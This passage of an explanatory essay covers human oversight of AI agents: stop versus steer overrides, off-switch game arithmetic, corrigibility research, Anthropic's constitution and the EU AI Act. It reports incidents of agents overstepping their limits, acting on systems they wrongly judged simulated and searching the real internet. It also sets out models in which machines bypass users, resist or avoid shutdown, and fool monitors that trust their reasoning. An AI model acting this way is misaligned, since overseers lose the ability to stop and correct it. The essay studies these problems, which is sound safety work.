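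A missing record is often much weaker evidence. Suppose the agent is 95% confident in the engineer's statement that a court case protects a folder, then finds that the case is not on the lawyer's list. If half of all new cases are missing from the list on their first day, the agent's confidence should fall only to about 90%. Private information is often absent from the records, so an agent that believed only what it could confirm there would lose most of the benefit of listening to people.

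The agent's response should also depend on whether the claim is a reason to hold back or to go ahead. Keeping the emails for another day does almost no harm, so the agent should keep them and check the list later. If the engineer says that nobody needs a folder and the agent may delete it, the agent should check before deleting it. An order to stop differs from both cases because it doesn't depend on a claim being true.

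When the evidence contradicts a person's claim, the agent should pause the actions that depend on the claim, continue any safe work, and report both the claim and the evidence. The person may know something that explains the conflict. But asking the same person "are you sure?" helps little if they will repeat the same mistake. In the security exercises, the agent needed an answer from someone who could inspect the network settings, rather than someone who had only read the instructions.

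The check should come just before the dangerous action, because agents can drift from an instruction. Anthropic inserted a reminder of the permitted targets into replays of the Mythos 5 incident. When the reminder came immediately before the model's next step, the model stopped 90% of the time. The rate fell to 55% with one step in between and to 40% with three.

A separate automated check can help if it doesn't rely on the agent's account. One of Anthropic's monitors would have missed the incident because it relied on Claude Mythos 5's reasoning that the systems were simulated. The check in Claude Code receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations. It would have blocked two of the three incidents that Anthropic analysed in depth.

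An agent also needs an acceptable way to give up on a task whose premise has failed. In another incident, the target machine had shut down, and an internal research model went looking for it on the real internet. Anthropic replayed the incident with an added instruction that the model could end the task without penalty if it gave a valid reason. The model ended the task within four turns in every replay that started when it found the machine gone. It ended the task within ten turns in only 40% of replays that started later, when it was already debating whether the internet was real.

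## Which overrides should need no justification?

Organisations have good grounds for making overseers justify replacing an algorithm's decision, because people often override badly. Those grounds are weaker when the overseer only wants the system to stop. Stopping an AI system leaves it doing nothing, while steering makes it do something else. An engineer who refuses to let an agent delete a folder stops it, but if she tells it to delete a different folder, she steers it.

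Someone who can only stop a system has little scope for favouritism. A manager could get a cousin a job by steering a hiring system, but not by halting it. Most stops are also easy to reverse, since the system can resume later. But stopping requires that doing nothing be fairly safe. That isn't so in a bail court, where a defendant whom the judge doesn't release stays in jail. The poor record of judges, probation officers and hiring managers is therefore weak evidence about stop buttons.

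### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses when a machine gains by letting a person switch it off. The machine can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the machine off. The machine aims to maximise the action's value to the person, U, but is uncertain what U is. If the machine is switched off, the value is 0.

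Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average. A person who always knows which case it is will allow the good action and stop the bad one, so deferring is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. If the person instead makes the wrong choice with probability e in either case, deferring is worth

8 × (1 − e) − 4 × e = 8 − 12e

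This is more than 4 only if e is below one third.

With a faultless person, the machine never loses by waiting, and it gains whenever it thinks the action could be either good or bad. The gain depends on the person's choice being connected to U. If lightning switched it off, the machine would learn nothing about whether the action was good. The person may also know a key fact that the machine doesn't, such as a broken leg. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that without such a fact, even a machine with perfect knowledge of the person's values could choose disastrously.

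The more confident the machine is, the more reliable the person has to be. The next table keeps the payoffs at +10 and −20 and varies only the machine's estimated probability that the action is good.

| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to a faultless person | Deferring pays if the person errs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
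| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 99.9% | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.2% |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has little doubt about what it should do and the toddler has poor judgment, so it would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch. In their main model of human error, people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, so deferring to them is more attractive than it would be if their error rate were constant. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any beliefs the machine might have and any pattern of human error.

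Designers could make a machine defer more by making it less certain than the evidence warrants, but it would then propose worse actions. The loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

### Imperfect orders and private information on both sides

The off switch only lets a person stop the machine. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies steering, where a person orders a robot to take particular actions. The robot can follow each order literally, or use the orders to infer what the person wants and act on that. If the person sometimes gives poor orders and the robot has the right model of people, acting on what the person wants works better than literal obedience, but it requires the robot to disobey sometimes.

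The result changes if the robot's model leaves out something the person cares about. A travel-booking robot might assume that people care only about price and speed. If a traveller who is afraid of flying orders a train ticket when the flight is cheaper and faster, the robot treats the order as a mistake and books the flight, because no balance of price and speed favours the train. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots missing such features obeyed too little and could do worse than a blindly obedient robot. Robots that also considered irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary but still did better than the blindly obedient one.

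Milli and colleagues suggest that a robot should start by obeying every order while checking whether its model can explain them. If the model often can't, the robot should keep obeying. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but err on the side of obedience for now.

The machine may also know things that the person doesn't. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give the example of an assistant that has code for deleting a user's files. Only the user knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, and only the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

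| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Not running the code is worth 0. If the assistant always asks permission without describing the code, the user should approve only on version 2.0, and the average payoff is 1. The best plan is for the assistant to run legacy code at once and ask only about modern code, for an average payoff of 1.75. Under this plan, the user can infer from a request that the code is modern. The assistant therefore has an incentive to bypass a perfectly rational user who shares its goal.

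Giving the user more information doesn't always make the assistant ask more often. In a variant with three operating system versions, the assistant should always ask when the user knows only whether the version number starts with 1 or 2. If the user learns the exact version, the best average payoff rises from 1 to 1.33, but the assistant must run one type of code without asking to achieve it.

The conflict in the original example would disappear if the prompt stated the type of code. The user could then make the right choice in all four cases, for an average payoff of 2. Garber and colleagues prove that, in general, a machine that can pass on everything it has observed can always defer without loss. But they also show that being able to pass on only part of that information can make the machine defer less. Their model assumes that deferring places no burden on the person's attention, which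 is unrealistic for an agent that takes hundreds of actions. They also warn that the payoffs may leave out some of what people want, so the plan with the highest payoff is not always the best one.

### When the machine's values are wrong

In all of these models, the machine uses its own beliefs to calculate whether deferring is worthwhile. If those beliefs are wrong, the machine is most likely to dismiss the overrides that matter most.

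Suppose a machine assigns a 99.9% probability to an action being good, and a person who is right 95% of the time presses the stop button. If the machine treats the press as ordinary evidence, its estimate will fall only to about 98%, and it will calculate an expected gain from ignoring the button. A machine that started at 80% would drop to about 17% and stop. If a programming mistake produced the 99.9% estimate, the button will fail in the kind of case it was built for.

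*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls a system corrigible if it tolerates or assists its developers' attempts to correct it or shut it down. The system must also not deceive them, should repair or report broken safety measures, and must keep any new systems it builds correctable. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) compares an incorrigible system to an employee crafty enough to prevent every attempt to fire them.

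Soares and colleagues argue that uncertainty about values is not enough to make a system corrigible. They imagine a machine told to maximise people's internal satisfaction. It may be unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better, and may accept people's advice on this, but it will still resist anyone who tries to stop it from drugging people. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) makes a similar point with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour and is unsure only about the colour. The title's "fully updated deference" refers to the related problem that a machine has no further reason to defer once it thinks it has learned everything people can teach it.

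*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a single programming error can make a machine ignore an order to shut down. The machine can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, depending on what the person wants. In 10% of cases, the programmers have made a sign error, so the machine counts the −50 as +54. It then takes the risky action whatever the person says, and ignores a later order to shut down. The error and the bad outcome coincide in 5% of cases, which lowers the average result by 2.5 points. Since the person can never gain more than 2 points, they lose on average by using the machine.

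If the machine's code instead forces it to obey shutdown orders, the person can ask for the safe action and shut the machine down if it goes wrong. This gives 1 point in the 90% of cases without the error and 0 in the rest, or 0.9 on average. But the machine may avoid the situation in which the shutdown button works, if it can, and the person would then face the same loss as before.

Rewarding the machine for shutting down is also hard to get right. Suppose it expects 10 points from finishing its task. If shutting down gives it 4, it has a reason to prevent anyone from pressing the button. If shutting down gives it 15, it has a reason to get the button pressed, and Soares and colleagues warn that it might deliberately do harm to achieve this. Equal rewards should make the machine indifferent, but Carey shows that a small side benefit, such as reusing the button's hardware, can be enough to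 make it avoid the button.

Carey recommends a shutdown module that is small and simple enough for developers to verify, and that works even when the rest of the system contains serious errors. The machine must also have no incentive to remove the module. Carey considers this feasible but does not provide a design.

### Should stopping be unconditional?

The main argument for an unconditional stop is that if people must give a reason for stopping the machine, someone has to judge that reason. If the machine judges it, a machine with wrong values can reject it. If a supervisor judges it, the machine keeps running in the meantime. People may also notice that something is wrong before they can explain it.

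Like the biopsy in the earlier example, a stop can also be worthwhile when it is probably unnecessary. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pause loses 1 point but prevents a loss of 1,000 points if the agent is about to do harm. If an engineer stops the agent whenever the chance of harm is 1%, 99 of every 100 stops will be unnecessary, but the stops will save an average of 9 points each. An organisation that required more than half of all stops to be necessary would discourage worthwhile stops.

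Some stops can cause harm. Halting an agent halfway through moving a customer database could leave the database unusable, and halting a system that controls a ventilator could kill the patient. Designers therefore have to define a safe halt for each system in advance. The database agent might undo its last step before stopping, and the ventilator might switch to manual control. The agent can also warn the person about what the stop will interrupt, as long as it doesn't make stopping depend on their answer.

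Whoever holds the switch may also misuse it. A manager might stop an agent that is about to uncover the manager's fraud, or an attacker might shut down a company's systems and demand a ransom. As the toddler example shows, it matters who can stop the agent, even when they don't have to give a reason. The company can restrict and authenticate access, log every stop, and let someone else restart the agent. It can also ask for an explanation afterwards, when asking won't delay the stop. These measures do not help if the attacker controls them too.

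Repeated stops can become a way of steering an agent, because an engineer who rejects every plan except the one she prefers has effectively chosen the plan. If she keeps stopping the same task, the company can keep the agent halted and ask someone else to decide what it should do next. The agent shouldn't infer its next step from the stop alone. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that when the same action can be best under two different goals, a machine that sees a person take it may be unable to tell for certain which goal the person has, even if the person never makes mistakes. Someone who stops an agent may dislike its goal, its method or only its timing.

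Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026 and used in training, makes a similar distinction between stopping and steering. Under it, Claude may disagree with an instruction and refuse to take part in something it finds wrong, but it should not use lies, sabotage or escape to resist people who are entitled to correct it or shut it down. During the current period of AI development, Claude should generally treat not undermining appropriate human oversight as more important than its other ethical aims, Anthropic's guidelines and helpfulness.

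According to the constitution, Claude has this priority because training may have given it mistaken beliefs or bad values without anyone noticing. Accepting correction loses little if Claude's values are good and may prevent a disaster if they are bad. Anthropic wants Claude to accept oversight whether or not it finds this argument convincing, which directly responds to the problem that Soares and Carey describe. Under the constitution, Claude should stop helping if someone steals the model but still not resist being shut down, so a thief could stop it but not direct it. However, Anthropic relies on training to produce this behavior, and training offers less assurance than the small, verified module that Carey recommends.

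### Overrides that are not predictions

Accuracy is also the wrong test for some overrides that do change a decision. Suppose an algorithm correctly predicts that an operation would add three years to a patient's life, but the patient refuses the operation. The patient may accept the prediction but care more about avoiding months in hospital. In that case, the refusal makes no forecast that a later outcome could prove wrong, and a competent adult doesn't owe the hospital a reason for refusing.

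Legal duties work differently, because the person who invokes one should be able to name it. The lawyer's hold on the old emails is valid even if they never affect the case. An auditor should check whether the case exists and whether the duty covers that folder, not whether anyone needed the emails. Similarly, if a law forbids a lender to use an applicant's religion, an override that removes religion's influence from a score could be right even if it makes the predictions less accurate.

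Overrides are harder to judge when an official or employee makes them to pursue a different objective from the algorithm's. A patient can decide what matters in their own treatment, but a hiring manager normally can't decide alone that the company should value sales more than how long employees stay. The manager should have to show that the company has adopted that aim, because otherwise people could describe almost any bias or habit as a difference in values. If the company has adopted it, it should change the algorithm's target so that applicants' chances don't depend on which manager they get.

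### The right to override in EU law

The EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems, such as some of those used in hiring, credit and policing, so that people can oversee them effectively (the current text is on the European Commission's *Article 14* page). This oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so better predictions are not its only goal.

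Article 14 of the EU AI Act lists steering and stopping separately. The people who oversee a system must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output in any particular situation, and to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. Both requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate". The article doesn't require a reason for using either power, but it also doesn't forbid an employer from asking for one.

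The article requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. It has no matching provision about people who override too often. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, it also requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. This makes it harder to act on the system's output, but not to reject it. EU or national lawmakers can waive the requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate.

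These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products covered by other EU safety laws. It attributes the delay partly to the late preparation of technical standards. Systems in use before the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

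Ben Green, who studies the use of algorithms in government, argues that such rules can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green surveyed 41 policies and found that they rely on people to do things the evidence suggests they mostly can't, such as reliably spotting an algorithm's mistakes. The policies can therefore make a flawed algorithm seem acceptable and shift the blame for its errors from the agencies and companies responsible to the staff who use it. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes a practitioner who similarly worries that too many people see human oversight as "a panacea".

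Green's criticism applies most directly to rules that rely on people to correct individual decisions. People with a stop button don't have to know the right answer, but they still have to notice that something is wrong. Most of the testers who approved dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment already had the power to refuse.

Green proposes that before a government agency relies on human oversight of an algorithm, it should have to justify using the algorithm at all and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could review the justification and the evidence before the agency adopted the system. Under this approach, an overseer could still stop the system without giving a reason, but the agency would first have to show that overseers notice when the system needs stopping.
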